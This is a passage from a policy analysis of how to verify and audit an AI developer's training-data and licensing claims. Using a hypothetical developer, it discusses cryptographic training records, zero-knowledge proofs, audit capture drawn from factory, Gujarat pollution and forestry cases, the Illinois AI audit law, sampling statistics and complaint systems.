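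*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that a model can show this pattern for every document the developer declared and still have trained on others. In the paper's tests, the 2023 method could not reliably detect added data. This matters to a publisher, who worries more about what Northmere left off its list than about whether it used everything on it.

Liu and Sharma's system, Witnesses, uses a signed chain and replays 1% of steps. The main difficulty is recording the weights, because saving billions of numbers at every step would be far too slow. Witnesses multiplies the weights by a fixed set of vectors to get a much smaller summary, then stores a fingerprint of that summary. Liu and Sharma prove that altering just a few weights almost certainly changes the summary. Someone who wants to cheat without changing the summary has to alter many weights, which a spot check during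 a replay is more likely to detect.

Witnesses also records a fingerprint of every fixed-length sequence of tokens in the data. A publisher could use these fingerprints to check whether its articles were in the declared data without seeing the rest. No existing transparency law appears to require this kind of yes-or-no check. Like any search for exact strings, the check would miss translations and paraphrases.

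Liu and Sharma assume that a dishonest developer controls the training script, the data, the memory and the storage, and may tamper with the program that produces the record. They require the training code to be short, so that nobody can hide a library inside it. The verifier also registers every attempt and treats an abandoned run as a failure, because otherwise a developer could keep restarting until the random checks happened to miss the false steps.

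In one experiment, the researchers tried to change how a model with 100 million parameters behaved on certain texts without changing the summary of its weights. Witnesses detected every altered model the researchers report. The researchers also inserted, removed and swapped training data, and the system detected these changes almost every time when the amounts were large enough to matter for poisoning. But these changes were spread evenly over the run. A developer who put all the undeclared text into one step would face only the 1% chance of detection given in the table.

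The largest model they tested had 2.02 billion parameters and ran on two chips. Witnesses made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 200 times as many parameters (405 billion), on about 8,000 times as many chips (16,384), so the overhead at frontier scale could be quite different. The researchers also timed training over only 100 million tokens, and Northmere's model processed 200,000 times as many.

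The trust assumptions are a bigger problem for a commercial certification scheme. Part of the software has to produce honest signatures on a computer that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma's mathematical guarantees assume that a strong cryptographic proof protects this part. The fast version they measured instead uses obfuscation, which scrambles the program to stop its user from extracting its secret keys or changing what it does. This may be enough for academics comparing models on a public leaderboard, the use Liu and Sharma had in mind. But a large company facing a billion-dollar lawsuit would have a strong motive to unscramble the program, and could hire excellent engineers to do it.

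The verifier also needs the starting weights and the finished model. *Witnesses* therefore suits developers who release their weights. Northmere offers its model only through its own servers, so it would have to give an auditor confidential access to its weights. If the run began from an earlier Northmere model, the auditor would also need a record of that model's training.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

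A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, could remove much of the need for trust or access. In principle, Northmere could prove that it produced its model by running a particular training program on the dataset matching its published commitment, while keeping the data, the program and the weights secret.

The obstacle is the amount of computation, because the software has to turn every calculation into equations that a verifier can check, and each training step involves an enormous number of calculations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues review the existing systems. One of the most advanced, VeriLoRA, takes about 250 seconds to prove one step for a model with 13 billion parameters, and it covers only a form of fine-tuning that leaves most of the weights unchanged. At that speed, proving Northmere's million steps one after another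 would take about eight years, and Northmere's steps are far larger.

These systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed, because they replace the chips' rounded decimals with exact arithmetic. That is acceptable for proving which model answered a question, but less so for proving what happened during training.

Two designs from 2025 reduce the computation needed by proving less. *ZKPROV* ties a model to a dataset that an authority has signed, without proving each training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* proves that training followed a declared program, but only for fine-tuning that changes a small set of added weights. Neither would show what went into a frontier model's pre-training, which uses most of its training data.

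Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design could work at frontier scale. The developer would publish commitments to its data, starting weights and model design before training, then commit to intermediate results during training. The auditor would choose steps at random, and the developer would rerun them on its own chips and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the results matched its commitments. The chips do the heavy calculation, so the proof only has to check samples of it.

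The auditor would also attach devices to the network cables between the developer's machines to fingerprint the traffic. This is the most valuable part of the proposal, because without it every entry in the record would come from the developer, who could train one model and produce a consistent record of another. But the devices can't observe traffic inside a single machine.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. An earlier estimate for conventional zero-knowledge methods put the overhead at about 500,000 times. Nobody has built the new system, and the researchers' estimate leaves out the cost of generating the proofs. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token and include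 many of the largest recent models. The researchers think a working prototype would take about three years, until mid-2029.

### Hardware attestation

A chip can also use a secret key, built in by the manufacturer, to sign a report containing a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. An auditor who knows the fingerprint of the approved training program can then confirm that the chip loaded it. If the program also computes a fingerprint of each batch of data, the signed reports can link the data to the run.

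This avoids the slow mathematics of zero-knowledge proofs, but the verifier has to trust the chip manufacturer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make suitable chips, which is a problem if governments want to verify each other's compliance. They estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop, certify and install. They are promoting a rival approach, so their estimate may be pessimistic. The developer also owns the chips and keeps them in its own building, where it could try to extract the keys without anyone noticing.

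| Method | Added cost | Largest scale tested | What can stay secret | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion parameters | The training method | The cryptography and an obfuscated program |
| VeriLoRA | About 250 seconds per step | 13 billion parameters, one fine-tuning step | The weights | The cryptography |
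| June 2026 proposal | 2–10% (estimate), plus the proofs | Not built | The data, weights and model design | The cryptography and the auditor's network devices |
| Verification chips | Unknown | Not yet available | Depends on the design | The chip's manufacturer |

A certification scheme does not need to wait for any of these. Northmere could publish a commitment to its data and keep a signed chain now. An auditor working on its premises under a confidentiality agreement could then replay a few hundred steps, relying on her access to Northmere's computers instead of a cryptographic proof. She would probably miss a single novel but would have a good chance of catching false entries that covered 1% of the run.

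### False labels at entry

A perfect record of training would show which documents the model processed and what label each one had, but the labels could still be wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that, on popular hosting sites, licence information was missing for more than 70% of datasets and more than half of the labels were wrong. The sites may have improved since.

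A later audit by the same initiative, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. It found that fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use. A researcher might, for instance, collect articles from a news site that forbids commercial use and publish them as a dataset under an open licence. If Northmere downloads the dataset and records it as "openly licensed", its label matches the researcher's, but the researcher had no right to grant that licence.

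Cryptography can't fix wrong labels, because a signature only proves who applied a label. A scheme could make wrong labels easier to find by requiring the developer to record the evidence behind each one, such as the contract number and the file as the supplier delivered it. The supplier could also sign a fingerprint of the delivery, as both partners confirm a sale in FSC Trace. This would stop Northmere from inventing a delivery, but it could still conspire with a supplier.

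The scheme would still need people to trace some labels back to the original owners. If 1% of "licensed" labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 documents with that label would have a 95% chance of including at least one error. To check each label, an auditor might have to write to a photographer or search for an old contract, which could take hours.

When Northmere discovers a mistake, it should add a correction and leave the original entry in place. An auditor could then see whether Northmere corrected the label before anyone complained.

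### Signatures that have to last

Copyright disputes can continue for many years after training, so the signatures on a training record have to remain trustworthy for just as long. Signature methods that are secure today may not remain so. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer, for example, could break many of them. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand such computers.

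If someone broke the signature method Northmere used in 2026, a forger could sign a false record in 2032 and date it 2026. Northmere could also disown a genuine record by claiming it was forged.

Witnesses uses a new signing key for each step and computes it from the previous one in a way that is hard to reverse. This protects earlier records if someone steals the current key. It would not help if an attacker could work out private keys from public ones, because the record contains the public keys for all earlier steps.

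The developer can protect the record better by giving the chain's final fingerprint to several independent parties as soon as training ends. A forger would then need a false record with the same fingerprint, and would have to break the hash function as well as the signatures to make one. New records should use post-quantum signatures. For older records, the developer and an outside witness could sign the final fingerprint again with a newer method, as long as they do so before anyone can break the old method.

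### Northmere's claims

Suppose Northmere had kept a signed chain for every stage of training and an auditor had replayed 1% of the steps. The record would help with each of its claims to a different extent:

| Northmere's claim | What the record would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model processed 4 trillion licensed tokens | How many tokens had the label "licensed" when the model processed them | Whether the labels were correct |
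| A contract covered each licensed document on the day of first use | The day of first use | Whether the contract was valid and the signer held the rights |
| No pages from 3,000 listed websites, or close copies of them | Whether any are in the declared data | A small amount of undeclared data |
| The privacy filter removed every crawled document that scored above 0.9 | Whether any such documents remained in the declared data | Whether the filter ran as described |

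The record would be particularly useful for the 250 billion "licensed" tokens that the news archive's deliveries could not account for, because the auditor could see what label those articles had when the model processed them. If Northmere had added the "licensed" label only after the audit began, she would have good reason to doubt that staff had simply recognised crawled copies of the archive's articles.

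To check the exclusion claim, she would need to search the text itself, because Northmere promised to exclude close copies as well as exact ones. She could do this on Northmere's premises and use the fingerprints to confirm that she was searching the same data the model had processed.

The filter ran before training, so it would need its own record. Northmere could commit to the raw crawl, the filter's code and the filtered result. The auditor could then run the filter again on a random sample of raw documents and check that Northmere had kept or deleted each one correctly. This would take much less computation than replaying training steps, because the filter scores each document separately. But Northmere would have to keep the raw crawl, since nobody can reconstruct a deleted document from its fingerprint.

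## Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

Even with a signed record of Northmere's training run, an auditor would still have to judge matters such as whether a contract allows AI training and whether the publisher that signed it held the rights. Northmere has a large stake in her conclusions, yet in most certification schemes a company in its position would choose and pay her firm.

### How auditors become captured

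Audit capture occurs when an auditor's reports favour the audited party because of money, choice of auditor or familiarity. It can happen without bribery or dishonesty. Suppose three firms offer to audit Northmere, and one of them reads contracts generously. Its auditors sincerely believe, for example, that a licence for "research and analysis" permits training AI models. Northmere and other developers prefer that firm, and after a few years it has most of the market.

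An auditor that already has the job may also fear losing it. A finding against Northmere could cost the audit firm next year's fee, while a missed fault has no consequences for it unless somebody else discovers it. Checking less also saves money, and a client that wants a clean report won't complain that the auditor left early. Familiarity is a subtler problem, because an auditor who returns every year gets to know the staff. She may find it hard to accuse them of anything, or may stop asking questions she thinks they have already answered.

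*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) measured how payment and familiarity affect factory inspections. A large auditing company gave the researchers its records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. It had carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 for brands that wanted to know whether their suppliers followed a code of conduct. The auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit, in areas such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. The researchers compared audits of the same factory so that lasting differences between factories would not distort the results.

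Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid. They recorded 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Teams recorded about one more violation when their best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses rather than two. All-female teams recorded 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more. Announcing the visit in advance made no clear difference.

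The 8% may understate the effect of money, because the brands usually decided who would pay. A factory that paid and could also choose among rival auditors would have more influence. The study also counts only the violations auditors wrote down. If one team recorded six and another seven, researchers can't tell which was closer to the truth without an independent measurement of the same factory.

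### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such measurements from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required many highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

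The system already had safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, each audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

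The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system, and the other 240 carried on as before:

| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
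| Back-checks | None that affected auditors | Unannounced repeats of a random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

A back-check independently repeats an auditor's measurements to judge the auditor. Staff from engineering colleges visited the same plant, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same point. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

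Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the existing system. About 56% of the colleges' readings were within the legal limits, compared with nearly 85% of the auditors' readings. The study therefore concludes that 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

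The reforms cut false reports of compliance by 80%, but auditors in the reformed system still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't be due only to better firms joining the reformed system.

The reformed system reduced plants' pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, measured about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's behavior, since it rarely took its harshest measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, unless the plant was far over the limit. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few extremely high readings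 in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the reduction shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, although they gave reasons for thinking the high readings were genuine.

The experiment tested all the reforms together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If nobody checks the auditors, they can keep a higher fee and carry on as before. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for its effect. But the researchers didn't randomly assign accuracy pay among auditors, so another change at the same time might have caused the jump.

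The setting also differs from certification. Two technicians with the same equipment should get similar readings from a chimney, but two lawyers may honestly disagree about a contract. A company can give up a voluntary label, whereas Gujarat's plants could not simply leave the scheme when the audits became stricter, though about 30% of them filed no report in a given year. The study lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the back-checkers might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors.

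Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the researchers belong. Software now picks the auditor, with no input from the plant or the regulator. The plant still pays for the audit, but at a fixed fee that it can't negotiate.

### Forestry audits that missed public convictions

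No study of the forestry schemes is as rigorous as the Gujarat study, but journalists have collected many cases in which auditors missed serious problems. For *Deforestation Inc.* (2023), the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and 39 media partners compared certificates with court files, inspection records and lists of environmental violations. They identified 48 auditing firms that had approved forest-products companies accused of offences such as logging in protected reserves or using false permits. Since 1998, communities, campaigners or governments had accused more than 340 certified companies of wrongdoing. About 50 of those companies were certified when a government agency fined or convicted them.

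In Finland, for instance, courts had fined two forestry companies for felling trees in protected areas, but the auditors did not mention the fines in their reports and the companies kept their certificates. An Indonesian monitoring network told the journalists that auditors there had missed violations by at least 160 companies in ten years.

The auditing firms conceded that auditors sometimes miss problems or fraud, but said this happens in only a small percentage of cases. Linda Brown, co-founder of the certifier SCS Global Services, accused critics of treating exceptions as the rule. ICIJ's figures aren't enough to settle the disagreement. Fifty companies in about 25 years is a small number in a system with tens of thousands of certificates, but many government databases don't name offenders, and nobody knows how many offences the authorities missed. An accusation is also much weaker evidence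 than a conviction. The figures do show that companies sometimes keep their certificates after a public finding of guilt.

Two cases in New Zealand show how that can happen. After a storm in 2018, logging debris caused damage around Tolaga Bay, and landslides occurred around Gisborne. Courts convicted forestry companies of breaking environmental law, and the judgments and press reports described what the companies had done. ASI, which accredits FSC's certifiers, later examined how Preferred by Nature and SGS had audited two of the companies. The NZ Herald published extracts from ASI's reports.

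Preferred by Nature had audited its client four times between 2019 and 2022, each time reporting full compliance with FSC's requirements on obeying the law, logging, soil erosion and waste. Only one audit included a visit to the client's forests in the Gisborne region, although the certifier knew about the landslides and the prosecution. The same person had conducted the audit in 12 of 17 years, including the last eight, and had worked alone on the final three.

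SGS's client pleaded guilty in January 2022, and a judge convicted it that August. SGS audited the company that November and found no breach of FSC's rules. SGS's 2020 audit report had listed five deaths in the client's Gisborne operations over four years but described no follow-up. One SGS auditor had worked on five consecutive audits, three of them alone, and SGS had not documented why it could not send someone else.

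In both cases the evidence was in published court decisions, so an auditor would not have needed to uncover a fraud. The pattern fits capture by familiarity, but ASI's findings do not prove it. The auditors may have been careless or short of time, or may have assumed that a matter already before the courts was not their concern. Whatever the reason, it would help if someone other than the auditor searched for court cases and news about the client before each audit, and the auditor had to address every result in writing.

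### What accreditation bodies do

An accreditation body checks a certifier by reviewing its procedures and its staff's qualifications, reading a selection of its audit reports, and sending assessors to watch some of its audits. If it finds a serious fault, it can demand a correction or suspend the certifier's licence. After the New Zealand reviews, the certifiers had to show ASI how the failures had happened, what they had corrected, and how they would know the correction had worked. ASI can also act against certified companies, and told ICIJ that it had "blocked" 88 of FSC's certificate holders in five years. It declined to answer questions about how companies approved by its accredited certifiers had later faced accusations of wrongdoing.

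This extra layer reduces one of the problems, because a forestry company unhappy with a strict certifier can hire another, but the certifier can't leave ASI without giving up its FSC business. But accreditation is a weaker check than the back-checks in Gujarat. An assessor who reads a certifier's files can confirm that it followed its procedures, yet the files may look in order even if the auditor never visited the right hillside. Assessors can also watch an audit, though most people work more carefully when observed.

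The New Zealand reviews were more like back-checks, because ASI compared the audits with outside evidence. But they came after several audits had missed the breaches. In Gujarat, auditors knew from the start that someone would repeat a fifth of their readings, but not which ones.

An accreditation body can also look for unusual patterns in certifiers' results. Suppose two organic certifiers inspect similar farms in the same region, and one penalises 10% of them while the other penalises 2%. The accreditation body could use this difference to decide where to send its own inspectors, though the figures alone would not show which certifier was right, since the first might be too harsh.

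### A few large clients and a few auditors

The problem is harder with AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) estimated that the organisations specialising in safety tests of frontier models had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. Developers take part voluntarily, negotiate the terms case by case, and can refuse a critical evaluator access to the next model, so an evaluator might soften its conclusions even if the developer paid it nothing.

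In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below those levels. If eight developers each paid the same fee, an audit firm would need seven of them as clients to keep each below 15% of its income. The eight could therefore support only one such firm, unless auditors also earned money from other work. If four firms audited two developers each, every developer would provide half of its auditor's audit income.

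Duflo and colleagues mention the opposing argument that a small market may encourage honesty because each auditor has a valuable reputation to protect. They add that recent American experience gives little reason to rely on reputation without oversight. Large, well-known firms dominated credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, and their ratings were unreliable despite their reputations.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that payment should never depend on the result and that lead auditors should own no shares in the developer they audit. People who move between developers and audit firms should wait before working on audits that involve their former employer. An oversight body, similar to the one that inspects American accounting firms, should set standards and review the audits. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they have an interest in the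 demand for audits, but these rules would also restrict their own employers.

The paper also sets out four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor can see and how far she has to trust the developer:

| Level | Length of audit | Estimated cost | Evidence about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | $300,000–600,000 | The developer's written statements |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Records of how the developer used its computers |
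| 3, high | Several years, ongoing | Several million dollars a year | Detailed logs, including cryptographic records |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The training data itself |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are rough. In January they thought that only the first level could be achieved immediately, and that the fourth might become possible in late 2027 if investment began soon.

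The paper would have auditors inspect training data only at its fourth level, which nobody can yet reach. But the paper is about safety and security, where an auditor can learn a good deal by testing the model. The fourth level is difficult mainly because it has to withstand a developer that is actively hiding things, with measures such as testing computer hardware for tampering. An auditor checking Northmere's licences could start more simply, by comparing files with contracts at Northmere's offices. She could not rule out an elaborate deception, but she would catch many ordinary mistakes and some dishonest claims. She would need to see the data itself, because a report based only on Northmere's written statements about its training would add very little to them.

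Her access would also have to protect the audit from Northmere. Brundage and colleagues want secure working environments in which the developer can't watch the auditor's tests. If Northmere could see which documents she had looked up, its staff could repair those records before she asked for them. A hash-based commitment to the records, published before the audit, would expose such changes.

### The Illinois audit law

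In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

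The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes some of the protections that Brundage and colleagues recommend. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the results. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must describe the methods and list any conflicts of interest.

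Compared with the Gujarat reforms, however, the law leaves the developer with a lot of control:

| | Gujarat reforms | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random | The developer chooses |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central pool | The developer pays a fee it negotiates |
| Back-checks | A random 20% of readings | None required |
| Pay for accuracy | In the second year | None |
| What the state receives | The auditor's report | A redacted copy of the report |

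Banning payment by results removes the most direct incentive for an auditor to be lenient, but an auditor who expects to lose the contract after a critical report has much the same incentive. The law doesn't limit how many years a developer may keep the same auditor. It also lets developers restrict note-taking and copying for security reasons. These restrictions are understandable, but they could make it hard for anyone else to review the auditor's work.

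The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator could compare an auditor's report with the back-check's findings.

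The audit covers one section of the law, which requires developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and to publish reports about their models. Nothing in that section requires a developer to disclose its data sources, hold licences or respect opt-outs, so the audit could cover training data only indirectly. If Northmere's plan said that it removed certain virology papers before training to reduce the risk of biological weapons, the auditor would have to consider whether it had followed the plan. A promise to pay newspapers would not belong in a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

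The law firm DLA Piper describes the Illinois law as the only American AI law that requires third-party audits, though a draft bill in Congress also deals with independent audits. Cooley (2026), another law firm, compares it with audits under the EU's Digital Services Act and a South Carolina law on online services for children, but those laws regulate online content. The EU's AI Act is more relevant for some "high-risk" systems, such as certain systems that identify people by their faces. If an outside body has to assess one of these systems, the Act lets it see the training data when the assessment requires it. For a general-purpose model like Northmere's, the Act requires only the public summary. For now, an audit of Northmere's licensing claims would have to be voluntary or part of a contract, perhaps with a publisher or a large customer.

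### Assigning an auditor to Northmere

A data scheme could copy the Gujarat arrangement fairly closely. Northmere and the other developers would each pay a fixed fee into a pool, and the scheme would assign each of them an auditor at random from an approved list. The fee would have to cover the full cost of the work, or auditors would have the same reason to skip checks as those in Gujarat did.

Random assignment is less effective when only a few auditors are on the list. If three firms qualified, Northmere could expect to be assigned each of them every few years and would have some reason to stay on good terms with all three. Developers would probably also ask for a veto, because a firm they didn't choose would see their trade secrets. The scheme should exclude a firm with a genuine conflict of interest, such as one that also advises a competitor, but an unlimited right to object would defeat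 the purpose, because a developer could choose its auditor by vetoing the other two.

Drawing a new auditor every year would not make sense either, because a newcomer might need months to understand how Northmere collects, filters and labels its data. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning a client's business takes an auditor a lot of work. A three-year term might be reasonable, with different people leading the work each year, since Short and colleagues found that audits recorded fewer violations when the same individual auditors returned. The scheme could widen the list of auditors by letting firms form teams, so that a lawyer who understands publishing contracts could work with an engineer from another firm who understands training records.

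If a scheme owner runs the pool and earns licence fees from every developer that uses its label, it too loses income when an auditor fails one. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including regulators, insurers, business customers and a levy on the industry, but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence on how well they work. A company that insured Northmere against copyright claims would want an accurate audit, because it would lose money if the audit were wrong. But it would be much less keen to publish the result, which might help the people suing its client.

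### How many files to check

The auditor can't examine every document, so the strength of her conclusion depends on how many she checks and how she picks them. As with replayed training steps, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the share of files with false records and *n* is the number she checks at random:

| Share of files with false records | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
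|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

A sample of 300 is almost as informative about 4 billion files as about 4 million, which makes auditing very large datasets more practical than it sounds. But a sample that small can miss a rare problem even when it affects many files. If Northmere had 4 billion licensed documents and 1 in 10,000 had a false record, 400,000 documents would have false records, and an auditor who checked 300 would find none of them 97% of the time.

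She should therefore limit what she claims from a clean sample. As a rule of thumb, if she finds no errors in *n* random checks, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 clean checks, she can write that probably fewer than 1% of the licensed files have false records, but she can't confirm Northmere's claim that every document has a valid licence. One false record would disprove that claim, but she could tell little from it about how common false records are. With one error in 300 checks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.008% and nearly 2%, so she would need to check more files and find out what caused the error.

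The calculation assumes that she recognises every false record she examines. If she recognised only half of them, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of finding a problem that affected 1% of files, and she would need about 600 checks to get back to 95%. Auditors of cocoa farms have this difficulty with child labour. Suppose an auditor visits 30 farms in a large cooperative, children work illegally on 5% of the farms, and a visitor to one of those farms has a one-in-two chance of seeing them on any given day. She would have only about a 53% chance of seeing any child working illegally. If the farmers knew when she was coming, the chance could be close to zero.

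Cost limits the sample too. If tracing the rights to one document took three hours, 300 checks would take one person about half a year, and 30,000 would take about 50 people a full year. A sensible auditor would use software for anything a computer can compare, such as whether a file matches what the supplier delivered, and have people check only contracts and ownership.

How the auditor draws the sample can matter as much as its size. She has to pick the files herself, after Northmere has fixed the list. If she picks files at random, a ten-word forum post is as likely to be chosen as a 100,000-word book. Northmere's claim is about tokens, so she could instead pick tokens at random and check the file that contains each one, which makes a file's chance of being chosen proportional to its length.

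False records often come from one source. Suppose a small data broker supplied 1% of Northmere's licensed files and a tenth of the broker's files were pirated. Only 1 in 1,000 licensed files would then be pirated. A random sample of 300 licensed files would include about three from the broker and have a 26% chance of catching the problem. Checking 30 of the broker's files instead would raise that chance to 96%. The auditor should therefore take a random sample of all the files, to support a statement about the whole, and extra samples from new suppliers, brokers and anyone facing a lawsuit. In New Zealand, Preferred by Nature's auditor made most of his visits outside Gisborne, where the landslides were.

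### Repeating the auditor's checks

Data is better suited to back-checks than pollution is. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so the auditor and the engineering college in Gujarat could get different readings and both be right. A second auditor at Northmere could examine the same file, contract and delivery record as the first. If Northmere had given both auditors the same evidence, any disagreement would come from their work or judgement.

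Suppose the first auditor approved all 300 files in her sample, but 15 of them had no valid licence. If another firm rechecked a random 60, the same 20% as in Gujarat, it would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 15. If she had wrongly approved only one file, the back-check would probably miss it, but one mistake in 300 is much weaker evidence of a bad auditor. The second firm should not know what she concluded, and she should not know in advance which files will be rechecked.

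The scheme could also test auditors by planting errors. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for secretly changing something an inspector ought to notice and seeing whether she reports it. Because the scheme draws the sample, it could add a few files it knows to be unlicensed, with records that make them look licensed. Northmere should not know which files these are, because it could warn an auditor whose leniency it valued.

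Some disagreements will be honest differences about the law, and accuracy pay could do harm if auditors lost money for reasonable readings of unclear contracts. An independent lawyer could decide the disputed cases without knowing which auditor gave which answer, and the scheme could leave truly doubtful cases out of the bonus calculation. The bonus should also reward correct answers, not the number of faults found, or auditors would have a reason to accuse Northmere of breaches it had not committed.

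## Complaints, penalties and public registers

An auditor who samples Northmere's files may miss a false claim that one of its engineers or suppliers would recognise immediately. Certification schemes therefore also rely on complaints, and on penalties large enough that lying is not worth the risk.

### Who finds fraud

Earthsight examined the ten cases that FSC has confirmed as fraud on its website since 2017. According to Mongabay, Earthsight concluded that outsiders had apparently triggered nine of them. FSC replied that its oversight was "proactive" and that journalists, campaigners and whistleblowers were only some of its sources. It gave Mongabay no examples, although earlier that month it had said it uncovered the false paulownia claims itself.

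FSC and Earthsight have also disagreed about what counts as a success. FSC once cited its action against 29 organisations, but Earthsight checked the public records and found that all 29 were subsidiaries or suppliers of Polyprom, a Ukrainian charcoal exporter that journalists and campaigners had exposed first.

Ten cases are too few to give a reliable percentage, and outside reports may be more likely to end in a public announcement. But the pattern continued in June 2026, when FSC (2026) announced that it had passed another outside report to ASI for investigation. Outsiders can rarely prove a case alone. Which? showed that some bamboo toilet paper was mostly wood, but only ASI, which had access to company records, could identify the supplier responsible.

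The American organic programme received 755 complaints in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *National Organic Program (NOP) Update*, a presentation by the official who runs it (Tucker, 2026). The programme resolved 700 cases and closed 241 at intake.

At the end of 2023, 69% of open complaint cases involved uncertified businesses that made organic claims, while 12% involved fraud, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025). The programme closed 499 cases that year. In 60% of them the business complied voluntarily, such as by getting certified or removing the claim from its website, and in 14% there was no violation. Organic claims by uncertified businesses are easier to notice than fraud, because anyone can see them on a farm's website but few people can tell that a certified farm sells more grain than it grows.

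Official checks can find problems the public would miss. USDA describes how officials at the port of Long Beach blocked more than 21 tons of pea protein after sampling and document checks. One shipment had no certified importer or valid import certificate, and another contained a prohibited substance. In 2025 the programme and the customs service also diverted about 12,000 tonnes of goods, worth $7.7 million, from the organic market to the conventional one.

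When someone complains about a certified business, the department usually asks the business's own certifier to investigate. The certifier knows the business well, but the business pays its fees, and upholding the complaint may mean admitting that its own audit missed the problem. Complaints about Northmere's data should go to the scheme owner or a regulator instead of its auditor.

### What outsiders need

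Outsiders first need to know who has a certificate and what it covers. The American programme's public Organic Integrity Database lists the location, status and certified products of every certified operation (47,566 in January 2025). The programme also publishes its settlements with companies, official decisions against them, and forged certificates that buyers should watch for. FSC's database shows which companies FSC has expelled, and now also which ones report no certified sales. A customer with a certified invoice from one of those companies has good reason to complain.

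These databases need maintenance. Tucker lists poor and incomplete data in the organic database among the programme's challenges.

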